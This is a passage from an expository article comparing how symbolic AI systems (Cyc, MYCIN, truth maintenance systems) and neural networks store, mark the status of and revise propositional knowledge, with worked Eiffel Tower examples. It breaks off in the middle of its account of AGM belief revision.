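# How symbolic systems and neural networks represent and revise propositional knowledge

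## Propositions, epistemic status and two ways to store knowledge

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that water contains hydrogen or that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It differs from knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. Computer programs store propositional knowledge in two main ways. A symbolic system stores structured expressions, much like sentences in a formal language, and reasons by applying rules to them. A neural network stores a large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units, and computes an answer by passing signals through those connections. Researchers call a model or theory connectionist if it places knowledge in learned connection strengths.

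The difference matters when someone wants to inspect or correct what a program stores. A person can open a file of sentences and delete the one about the Eiffel Tower, but nobody can find and remove that fact from a file of weights just by reading it. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued over how much follows from this, and in particular over whether storing propositions as separate sentences makes it easier to distinguish those that are known from those that are assumed or hearsay.

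### Propositions and beliefs

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Philosophers also use the word for the things people believe or doubt and for the meanings of sentences, and the Encyclopedia's *Propositions* (2005) questions whether a single kind of entity can be all of these. The answer makes little difference to the comparison of AI systems.

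*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding a proposition as true. In everyday English, "I believe so" suggests hesitation, but philosophers use the word without that suggestion and would say that people believe they have heads. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. People can also take other attitudes to the same proposition, such as doubting it or hoping it is true.

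Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief. Representationalists hold that a believer has a stored representation with the same content as the belief. In Jerry Fodor's version, that representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and it counts as a belief only if it is available for inference and planning. Dispositionalists look at whether a being tends to assent to the proposition, show surprise when it turns out false, and rely on it in making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would credit Rudolfo with beliefs about filing deadlines without knowing anything about the inside of his head. The standard objection is that behaviour does not always match belief, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong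 but keeps quiet.

On Fodor's account, anyone who says a neural network believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris must explain what in the network plays the role of the stored sentence. A dispositionalist would instead ask whether the network consistently answers, infers and acts as though the tower were there.

Epistemic status is a more practical notion that does not depend on who is right. It describes how a system holds a proposition and what support the system has for it. A system may hold a proposition as known, assumed by default until contradicted, doubtful, reported by someone, or withdrawn. Two tourists can both believe that the tower is in Paris, one because she has climbed it and the other because he read it in a guidebook. The proposition has a different status for each of them, so they would respond differently if a second guidebook contradicted the first.

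### From declarative sentences to language models

The symbolic approach to everyday knowledge goes back to a proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described the advice taker, a program that would solve problems by drawing conclusions from declarative sentences in a formal language. (The dates vary. McCarthy and Minsky place the talk at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and McCarthy's own web copy carries the date 1959.)

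McCarthy wanted programs that could be taught. A checkers program of the time could already adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position, but no program could discover an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy thought that a program could learn such a principle only if it could first "be capable of being told it". He considered representing behaviour with nerve nets, Turing machines and ordinary computer code, but argued that in all of them a small change at the level of ideas has no simple counterpart in the wiring or the code. Sentences are easier to change, since an instructor can add one while knowing little about the program's previous state. Their order matters less than the order of commands, which makes it easier to add afterthoughts, and each new sentence can combine with old ones to yield further conclusions. McCarthy granted that a procedure already written as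 commands runs faster.

McCarthy's worked example uses sixteen premises to get a traveller from a desk at home to the airport. They include *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)* and a rule that lets the program chain such facts together. In the discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to the chaining rule. If "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", he argued, the rule eventually implies that everything is next to everything else. McCarthy had not yet begun to program the advice taker.

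Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the symbolic approach its most general statement in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols (physical patterns), expressions built from symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Expressions persist until a process explicitly changes or deletes them.

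The physical symbol system hypothesis is the claim that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can, with the right organisation, show general intelligence. Newell and Simon compared the claim to the cell doctrine in biology and accepted that it could be false. They wanted to explain intelligent action as a whole. Their definition does not distinguish expressions the system holds as established from those it holds as guesses, so a designer who wants that distinction has to add it.

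Neural networks are at least as old as symbolic programs, though they attracted little research in the 1970s. Interest returned in the 1980s, above all with the two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The opening chapter, "The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing" by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, starts from tasks at which people far outdid the computers of the day, such as picking out objects in natural scenes, understanding language and recalling the right memory from a partial cue. These tasks require a person to weigh many weak clues at once. Readers of "I saw the sheep grazing in the field" take the sheep to be grazing, but readers of "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York" take the speaker to be flying, and grammar alone does not settle either case. Neurons are too slow to work through such clues one after another, so the chapter proposes models in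 which many simple units work in parallel.

Each unit in such a model has an activation, a temporary number that the network computes while processing an input. The weights on the connections persist between uses. McClelland and colleagues stress that the network stores weights that re-create a learned pattern when given a suitable cue, rather than a copy of the pattern. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) had already described the memory of an event as the change the event makes to the weights, with the traces of separate events superimposed.

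This gave anyone modelling the mind a choice about where to begin. As McClelland and Jenkins explain in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, one can take symbols as the building blocks or expect symbolic behaviour to emerge from simple units that are not symbols. The 1986 chapter did not deny that people think in sequences of ideas. It compared its models to subatomic physics, which describes the inside of atoms without denying that atoms interact.

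Language models came out of the connectionist line, but engineers built them for a different purpose, which was to predict and produce text. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each candidate next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody enters facts one at a time during this training, but a network that must often continue the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes better predictions if its weights favour "Paris", so facts enter the weights as a by-product. A user can also supply facts in the prompt, the text that the model receives at the time of use. These facts reach the model as written sentences and do not change the weights.

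### The Eiffel Tower, stored twice

Suppose that a guidebook contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Two consequences follow, given some ordinary background knowledge: the tower is in France, and a visitor to it pays in euros. In McCarthy's notation, with a note of the source added, a symbolic system could hold the matter like this:

```
1.  at(EiffelTower, Paris)                 source: guidebook
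2.  at(Paris, France)                      source: atlas
3.  at(x, y), at(y, z)  →  at(x, z)        rule
4.  at(x, France)  →  pays_in(x, euro)     rule
```

Here "at" means "lies within", which avoids Bar-Hillel's objection. Lines 1, 2 and 3 yield *at(EiffelTower, France)*, and line 4 then yields *pays_in(EiffelTower, euro)*, meaning that a visitor to the tower pays in euros. The deduction does not use the source notes.

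For the neural version, a very small network is enough. McClelland and colleagues describe a pattern associator, a network that links one pattern of activations to another, and use it to connect the sight of a rose with its smell. The same design can connect a question with its answer. Take four input units and four output units. Let the input pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) stand for the question where the Eiffel Tower is, and the output pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) for "Paris". The choice of patterns is arbitrary. Each weight is the product of the two activations it connects, divided by four because there are four inputs:

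*w*ᵢⱼ = ¼ · *b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the activation of input unit *j* and *b*ᵢ the activation of output unit *i*. This gives sixteen weights:

```
                 input 1   input 2   input 3   input 4
output 1          +0.25     −0.25     +0.25     −0.25
output 2          +0.25     −0.25     +0.25     −0.25
output 3          −0.25     +0.25     −0.25     +0.25
output 4          −0.25     +0.25     −0.25     +0.25
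```

To retrieve the answer, the network multiplies each input by its weight to a given output unit and adds the products. Output 1 receives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, because the two negative inputs are multiplied by negative weights. Output 3 receives −1 by the same arithmetic. The full output is (+1, +1, −1, −1), the pattern for "Paris".

The fact is spread across all sixteen weights. If the top left weight drops to zero, output 1 falls from 1 to 0.75 and the answer is still recognisably "Paris". Nothing in the weights shows that the fact came from a guidebook, since the same pair of patterns taken from a novel would have produced the same weights. The network also can't produce "France" or "the euro" unless further training links patterns for them to suitable questions. A language model has many layers and often billions of weights, so this toy network shows only the form of the storage.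 It takes experiments to find out whether a large network also learns something about sources, doubts and consequences.

### Storage, status and revision

Debates about the two kinds of system often run three questions together.

- **Storage:** where in the system is the proposition, and is it explicit, that is, an item of its own that someone can find, read and remove?
- **Status:** what in the system marks the proposition as known, assumed, doubted, reported or withdrawn?
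- **Revision:** when the proposition changes, what else changes with it, and what ought to?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the source notes were removed from the four lines above, the storage would be just as explicit, but a careful measurement would look the same as a wild guess. Conversely, a network's activations might carry a usable signal of doubt even though the network stores no sentence separately.

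Revising a proposition can change what follows from it. If engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, it would no longer be in France. Visitors would still pay in euros, but now because Italy uses the euro. If the engineers rebuilt it in London instead, both consequences would be false. If the symbolic system had already derived *at(EiffelTower, France)* and stored it as line 5, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in line 1 would not change line 5, because expressions in a physical symbol system stay until some process removes them.

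Philosophers have noticed the same thing about sentences in the head, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with maps. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast. Changing a stored sentence from "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km north" leaves every other sentence unchanged until someone works out the consequences. This may count in favour of sentences as a theory of people, since people do fail to work out consequences and end up with inconsistent beliefs. For an engineer it means extra work. Explicit storage makes it easy to find the line about Paris, but to get France and the euro right after the move, the program must either derive all its conclusions again or store a justification for each one, recording the statements it rests on.

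## How a symbolic system stores a statement and marks its status

A program needs far more than four lines about the Eiffel Tower to have everyday knowledge. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd began writing this knowledge by hand into a system named Cyc. They wanted to record what books leave out because every reader already knows it. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

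Lenat doubted that programs could acquire background knowledge from text unaided. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. A program that lacks such knowledge can't read well enough to acquire it. His solution was to have people enter about a million statements first, so that the program could then learn more by reading.

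### Entering an assertion

Cyc's staff looked for missing knowledge in ordinary prose. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The writer assumes the reader knows that horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member records this knowledge and generalises it as far as possible, here to "animals have heads". A software tool can help, for instance by generalising "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The staff member has to stop there, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

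The person then writes the statement in CycL, the system's logical language. "People love their children" becomes:

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x is a parent of some y, x loves y. A second tool shows the person entering a new assertion any existing assertions that seem to conflict with it. Often both are right under different assumptions, so the person puts each in a suitable microtheory, a named collection of assertions that share assumptions.

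Cyc's first version used a less expressive language, which described each object by a list of slots and fillers, much as a form does. Slots suit facts that link two things, but they are awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", for "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", and for any statement about another statement. Lenat's team therefore moved to an extended version of predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some".

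### The status markers

In Lenat's 1995 account, the basic marker is *true by default*. The inference engine can use an assertion marked this way until it finds a better argument against it. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but a surgeon in the middle of a heart operation is an exception.

Microtheories handle exceptions that come in groups. One microtheory assumes that there is adequate light and that the people involved can see. Another assumes total darkness and contains "You cannot see anything". The two assertions do not conflict, since no single microtheory contains both. The engine can import an assertion from one microtheory into another, but it must add any assumptions the two microtheories do not share. The assertion about noses becomes an assertion about what people could see if there were light when the engine imports it into the microtheory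 that assumes darkness.

A microtheory can also hold what a person or group believes, or what is true in a work of fiction. Lenat and Marcus mention one for *Star Wars*, in which Cyc can name several Jedi, but in the RealWorld microtheory Cyc answers that there are none. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived microtheories in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones by 2023.

The other two markers depend on CycL's ability to refer to each assertion as an object. Someone can enter "Assertion A is less likely than Assertion B", as Lenat's team did in effect when they recorded that the rule about noses fails more often than the one about hearts. Someone can also record where assertions came from, as in Lenat's example "Most of the rules about meningitis were entered by an expert in 1975". Further rules can refer to these notes, so they are more than comments for human readers.

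### From a query to an answer

Lenat and Marcus work through an example in which an engine is asked whether a person is smiling as they watch their daughter take her first step. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines "a daughter is a child" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters", then applies this to the person. Other rules connect a loved one's achievement with happiness and happiness with smiling. After several more steps, the engine derives both a statement and its negation, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes, and the chain of steps also serves as the explanation.

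Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a mathematical proof because its premises are only usually true. The more premises an argument needs, the less likely they are all to hold. If six premises each held independently in 95 cases out of 100, all six would hold together in only about 74.

Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to decide which to prefer. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, and that most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque. One of the rules favours the more specific argument, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque. The losing argument and the assertions it used stay available.

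### The Eiffel Tower in Paris, Tokyo and Rome

Suppose that a novelist puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and that a man named Marco wrongly believes it is in Rome. In a simplified notation, with invented names for the microtheories, a system like Cyc could store all of this at once:

```
Geography       g1.  at(Paris, France)
                g2.  at(Tokyo, Japan)
                g3.  at(Rome, Italy)
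                g4.  at(x, y), at(y, z)  →  at(x, z)

RealWorld       r1.  at(EiffelTower, Paris)
                r2.  believes(Marco, at(EiffelTower, Rome))

TheNovel        n1.  at(EiffelTower, Tokyo)

MarcosBeliefs   m1.  at(EiffelTower, Rome)

About r1        source(r1, guidebook)
                entered_by(r1, Anna, 1995)
```

The other microtheories are specialisations of Geography, so its lines also hold in them. A query for the tower's country returns France in RealWorld, Japan in TheNovel and Italy in MarcosBeliefs. Line r2 is true in RealWorld even though the sentence inside it is false, and the engine is not allowed to extract that inner sentence and use it. If Marco visits Paris and corrects his belief, someone can delete r2 and m1 without changing r1.

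The novel is harder to represent than it looks, because TheNovel ought to inherit most of RealWorld. Its characters presumably have noses and need to be awake to eat. But if TheNovel inherits everything, it also inherits r1, and the engine then has one argument for Paris and another for Tokyo. The preference for the more specific argument would pick Tokyo, but somebody still has to decide how much else changes, such as whether the novel's Paris has an empty lawn where the tower used to be.

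Doubt is easy to mark, but only roughly. If a person reads in an old brochure that the tower stays open until midnight, they can enter that claim and add that it is less likely than r1. This ranks the two claims but doesn't specify how doubtful the brochure's claim is. The example also has no separate marker for what is *known*. Line r1 and a rule of thumb about noses are both true by default, and only the notes on their sources show that one has better support.

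### Why Cyc gave up numbers

Cyc's developers originally gave every assertion a numeric certainty factor. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan had devised these factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. The doctors who supplied its rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, so each rule needed some measure of its strength. A factor lies between −1 and 1 and states how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. When two rules with positive factors *x* and *y* support the same conclusion, the program combines them as

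*x* + *y* − *xy*

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016, which is the upload date; the article is older) illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson, a practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing, and the rule for his call has a certainty factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, also calls, and the rule for her call has a factor of 0.9. Together the calls give the alarm a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. Another rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the burglary has a factor of 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

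The formula has a basis in probability theory. Let λ be the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Heckerman shows that a positive factor can be read as (λ − 1)/λ. Watson's 0.5 means λ = 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 means λ = 10. If the calls are independent given whether the alarm rang, Bayes' theorem lets us multiply the two values of λ. The product is 20, so the combined factor is 19/20, which is again 0.95.

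The formula for combining certainty factors can give the wrong result when the evidence is not independent. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. A listener who learns that all three reports came from one source should become less confident, but the formula gives the same total either way. A certainty factor records the strength of the support but not its origin, and epistemic status is supposed to include both.

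MYCIN's factors also mixed several things together. Rule writers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because the infection is often fatal, so those factors partly reflected the harm of missing it. A factor of 0.2 could mean either that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly exact 20 per cent or that the rule writer was only 20 per cent sure of the connection.

Yet MYCIN worked well in its own field. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the program recommended the same therapy as before in all ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, its list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but its therapy changed in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so the exact factors seldom affected the treatment.

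MYCIN had about 500 rules in one branch of medicine. Lenat objected that certainty numbers become unmanageable once dozens of people invent them for hundreds of thousands of rules. People know it is very likely that a person can see another's nose but not their heart, but they don't know that the certainty is 0.99982. Worse, any two numbers can be compared, so the number one person chose for a rule about weddings may accidentally outrank a colleague's number for a rule about traffic. Builders of expert systems adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. Cyc kept numbers only where it had statistics, and otherwise relied on explicit comparisons between assertions that someone had a reason to compare.

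Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* recommends a remedy that keeps numbers. Belief networks store probabilities and record which propositions depend on which. Shortliffe had helped invent certainty factors, which makes his support for replacing them somewhat more credible. Cyc gives up numbers but records the origin of each argument, so a rule could discount three reports that share a source, if somebody wrote that rule. Cyc has no general way to decide whether three weak arguments outweigh one strong one.

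### Expressive language and slow inference

Reasoning takes longer in a more expressive language. Many symbolic systems avoid this problem by using a knowledge graph, which stores simple links such as "Paris, capital of, France" and can be queried quickly. But a knowledge graph has no good way to express that Marco believes something false, let alone that one government wants another to worry about what a third will do. Cyc's developers kept such statements and searched for a fast, general method of reasoning with them. Lenat and Marcus call that search a trap and suspect that no such method exists.

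Cyc stores many assertions more than once. The CycL version records what the assertion means, and specialised programs keep further versions in forms that suit particular kinds of question. One of these programs handles chains of location. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, but this program works out every chain in advance and looks up the answer. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The drawback is that *at(EiffelTower, France)* is now stored in a separate table, which truth maintenance has to update if the tower moves.

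Cyc's general theorem prover was meant as a last resort. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row reached it and timed out, and that his team quietly switched it off around 2013. The only difference anyone noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc's inference is therefore incomplete, meaning the engine may never derive a conclusion that follows from the stored assertions. Lenat had accepted this by 1995 in exchange for expressiveness and speed. If Cyc finds no argument that the tower is in France, the proposition may be false, a premise may be missing, or the engine may have run out of time.

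### What hand entry cost and what it achieved

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, Cyc held roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms, and had inferred and stored millions more statements. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus put the total at tens of millions of assertions after 2,000 person-years. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. On these figures, each person-year produced about 10,000 assertions in the first decade and about 15,000 over the whole four decades, so the work never became dramatically faster. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

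Counting a system's assertions can mislead, as Lenat pointed out, and what the system can do is a better measure. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and its staff wrote one general rule, that occupations are separate unless one is a kind of the other, instead of a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

In a chemistry test that the company Vulcan began in 2002, Cycorp and two other teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a textbook. Three chemistry professors then marked their systems' answers to 100 new questions. All three systems scored above 40 per cent with most of the markers, close to the average for human candidates. Cycorp's system, Cyc, came third by a small margin. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but the team could not show that the extra knowledge had helped. Cyc could explain every answer it got right, but some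 of the explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the markers complained that trivial steps buried the chemistry.

Cyc also had commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies, in which doctors would type a request in English and receive the reasons for each match. The larger hope was that Cyc would reach a critical mass and then educate itself by reading, but this did not happen. In 2023 its staff were still checking each axiom by hand. Liu concludes that the project failed and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

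Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that neural networks and knowledge graphs have made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including translation and grammar checking. But they think his question of how far a system can get without hand-written common sense is still open, and that robot planning especially is held back by the lack of a shared store of such knowledge. Outsiders have been able to learn little about this question from Cyc itself, because Cycorp restricts access and the open version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

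## How a symbolic system revises what it holds

A symbolic system can keep a stored conclusion, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in France, after it has removed the premises that led to it. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a general remedy, the truth maintenance system, which stores each statement with the reasons for it. A few years later Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what conditions any rational change of belief must meet, whichever program carries it out. Researchers call the whole subject belief revision.

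### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's design splits a reasoning program into a problem solver and a truth maintenance system, as de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*. The problem solver holds the knowledge of the subject and draws the inferences. It passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which records it and works out which statements currently have support. The truth maintenance system treats a statement such as *at(EiffelTower, Paris)* as a bare symbol, without interpreting its contents, and tracks only the links between symbols. It can't check whether a statement is true, and Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" "a less deceptive name".

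Each statement gets a node, and each node can have one or more justifications. A justification consists of two lists of other nodes, an IN-list and an OUT-list. It is valid when every node on its IN-list is labeled IN and every node on its OUT-list is labeled OUT. A node is labeled IN if at least one of its justifications is valid, and OUT otherwise.

The OUT-list makes assumptions by default possible, such as trusting a guidebook unless there is a sign that it is unreliable. For the Eiffel Tower, the nodes could look like this (the general rules are left out to save space):

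```
node                                        IN-list    OUT-list
N1  the guidebook lists the tower in Paris  empty      empty
N2  the guidebook is unreliable             (no justification)
N3  at(EiffelTower, Paris)                  N1         N2
N4  at(Paris, France)                       empty      empty
N5  at(EiffelTower, France)                 N3, N4     empty
N6  pays_in(EiffelTower, euro)              N5         empty
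```

N1 and N4 are premises. Their justifications have two empty lists, so they are valid whatever happens elsewhere. N2 has no justification, so it is OUT. That makes N3 IN, and N5 and N6 follow.

Now suppose the publisher admits that nobody checked the guidebook. The problem solver gives N2 a justification with two empty lists, and the truth maintenance system relabels the nodes:

1. N2 has a valid justification and becomes IN.
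2. N3 has only one justification, which needs N2 to be OUT, so N3 becomes OUT.
3. N5 needs N3, and N6 needs N5, so both become OUT.
4. N4 does not depend on the guidebook and stays IN.

OUT means that the system has no support for a statement, not that the statement is false. A node for "the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" would also be OUT here. Relabelling keeps the nodes and their justifications, so if the admission turns out to be a prank and the problem solver withdraws it, N3, N5 and N6 become IN again without any new inference. If an atlas had given N3 a second justification, N3 would have stayed IN throughout.

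Doyle's system also requires every IN node to have noncircular support. Suppose a ticket agency lists the tower under Paris because the tower is there, and the problem solver also treats the listing as evidence of where the tower is. Without this requirement, the nodes for the listing and the location could keep each other IN after the guidebook is removed.

Some sets of justifications have no acceptable labelling. For example, if a node's only justification has that same node on its OUT-list, the node should be IN exactly when it is OUT. De Kleer notes that such loops could keep the program running forever, and that detecting them took a lot of computation.

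### Finding the assumption behind a contradiction

Suppose instead that the guidebook is still in good standing, and the problem solver comes across a postcard that shows the tower in Rome. It adds four nodes, the last of which it marks as a contradiction:

```
node                                        IN-list    OUT-list
N7  the postcard shows the tower in Rome    empty      empty
N8  the postcard is unreliable              (no justification)
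N9  at(EiffelTower, Rome)                   N7         N8
N10 CONTRADICTION                           N3, N9     empty
```

N10, the contradiction, comes out IN, so the system has to give up an assumption. Doyle's system follows the justifications back from N10 and collects the assumptions behind it, whereas simpler programs undid their most recent assumption even if it was unrelated. An assumption is a node that is IN through a justification with something on its OUT-list. In this case, the search finds N3 and N9.

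The system then picks one of them as the culprit, say N9. To make N9 OUT, it must make a node on N9's OUT-list IN, and the only candidate is N8. It gives N8 a new justification whose IN-list combines N9's IN-list with the remaining assumptions, so the new list contains N7 and N3. In words, the postcard is unreliable because it shows the tower in Rome, but the tower is in Paris. N8 becomes IN, and N9 and N10 become OUT.

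The system rejects the postcard only as long as its reasons for doing so hold. If the publisher now makes its admission about the guidebook, N3 becomes OUT and N8 loses its justification. N9 then becomes IN, and the system places the tower in Rome although no new evidence for Rome has arrived. This is reasonable, since the postcard is the only source left. But the choice of culprit was arbitrary. If the system had picked N3 instead, it would have concluded that the guidebook was unreliable because of the postcard.

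### Labelling statements with sets of assumptions

De Kleer came to the subject from electronics. His program for finding faults in circuits assumed that each component worked, predicted the voltages, and compared them with measurements. A mismatch meant that at least one assumption behind the prediction was false. To choose the next measurement, the program had to keep track of several conflicting hypotheses at once, but Doyle's system allowed only one consistent set of IN nodes at a time. Switching between sets was slow and awkward.

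De Kleer's assumption-based system therefore drops the IN and OUT labels. Instead, it labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which the statement follows. Let G stand for trusting the guidebook, A for trusting an atlas that also puts the tower in Paris, and P for trusting the postcard. The labels are then:

```
at(Paris, France)              { {} }
at(EiffelTower, Paris)         { {G}, {A} }
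at(EiffelTower, France)        { {G}, {A} }
at(EiffelTower, Rome)          { {P} }
pays_in(EiffelTower, euro)     { {G}, {A}, {P} }
CONTRADICTION                  { {G, P}, {A, P} }
```

The empty set in the top line means that the statement that Paris is in France holds under any assumptions. Each set in a label must be consistent, and the statement must follow from it. Every consistent set from which the statement follows must either be in the label or contain a smaller set that is. No set in the label may be larger than necessary, so the line about France omits {G, A} because {G} is enough.

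The system checks whether a statement holds under certain assumptions by looking for a set in the statement's label that is a subset of those assumptions. Someone who trusts only the postcard can conclude that visitors to the tower pay in euros, but not that the tower is in France. A user can withdraw the guidebook without any relabelling by asking about {A} instead of {G, A}.

A contradiction does much less damage in this system. De Kleer calls an inconsistent set of assumptions, such as {G, P}, a nogood. The system removes each nogood, and every larger set that contains it, from all other labels. A statement that needed both sources, such as "the tower stands in two capital cities", then has an empty label. Everything that follows from the guidebook alone or the postcard alone stays available.

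The labels also record when pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption, which certainty factors did not. If several news reports share one source, and someone has entered the assumption that this source is right, every set in the label for the reported event contains that assumption.

The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption. Three assumptions give eight sets, of which five are consistent in this example, and twenty give more than a million. De Kleer recommended his system for problems where one wants all or many of the solutions, and accepted that a system like Doyle's suits a search for just one. Neither system has a built-in way to determine whether the guidebook should be trusted more than the postcard.

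### The AGM theory

Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes to legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences. Their 1985 joint paper gave the field its standard theory, called AGM after their initials. It describes the result of a change but not how a machine should store or compute it.

The theory represents what someone believes as a belief set *K* that contains all of its own logical consequences, written *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*K*) is everything that follows from *K*. No real person or program works out all the consequences of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi answered this problem by treating a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe.

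There are three operations. Expansion, written *K*+*p*, adds *p* and removes nothing, so that *K*+*p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}). Contraction, *K*÷*p*, removes *p* and enough else to stop *p* from following. Revision, *K*\**p*, adds *p* and removes whatever must go to keep the result consistent. Six basic postulates govern revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K*\**p* = Cn(*K*\**p*) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
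| Success | *p* ∈ *K*\**p* | The result contains the new statement. |
| Inclusion | *K*\**p* ⊆ *K*+*p* | The result contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new statement and what follows from them. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K*\**p* = *K*+*p* | If the new statement conflicts with nothing, nothing goes. |
| Consistency | *K*\**p* is consistent if *p* is | Only a self-contradictory statement leads to a contradictory result. |
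| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K*\**p* = *K*\**q* | The wording of the new statement makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that if *q* is compatible with *K*\**p*, then revising by "*p* and *q*" gives the same result as revising by *p* and then adding *q*.

The postulates for contraction similarly require that the result, *K*÷*p*, contain all its own consequences and no new beliefs, and that it not contain *p* unless *p* is a logical truth. If *p* was not in *K*, then *K* stays the same. Contracting by logically equivalent statements gives the same result. The sixth postulate, Recovery, requires that adding *p* back restore all the original beliefs, so that *K* ⊆ (*K*÷*p*)+*p*.

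The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

*K*\**p* = (*K*÷¬*p*)+*p*

To accept that the tower is in Rome, a symbolic system first removes the belief that it is not in Rome and then adds the belief that it is. The order matters because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Adding *p* to a belief set that contains ¬*p* would produce the set of all sentences, and a later contraction could not recover the original beliefs.

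### Two minimal revisions of the same beliefs

Ben believes that his friend Clara is at the Eiffel Tower (*p*) and that if she is there, she is in Paris (*p* → *q*). Clara then calls to say that she is not in Paris (¬*q*). Ben's belief set is everything that follows from *p* and *p* → *q*, and he has to revise it by ¬*q*.

By the Levi identity, he first has to contract by *q*. AGM considers the largest subsets of his beliefs that do not imply *q*, which are called remainders. There are two:

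- Cn({*p*}) keeps the belief that Clara is at the tower and gives up the rule that anyone at the tower is in Paris.
- Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}) keeps the rule and gives up the belief that Clara is at the tower.

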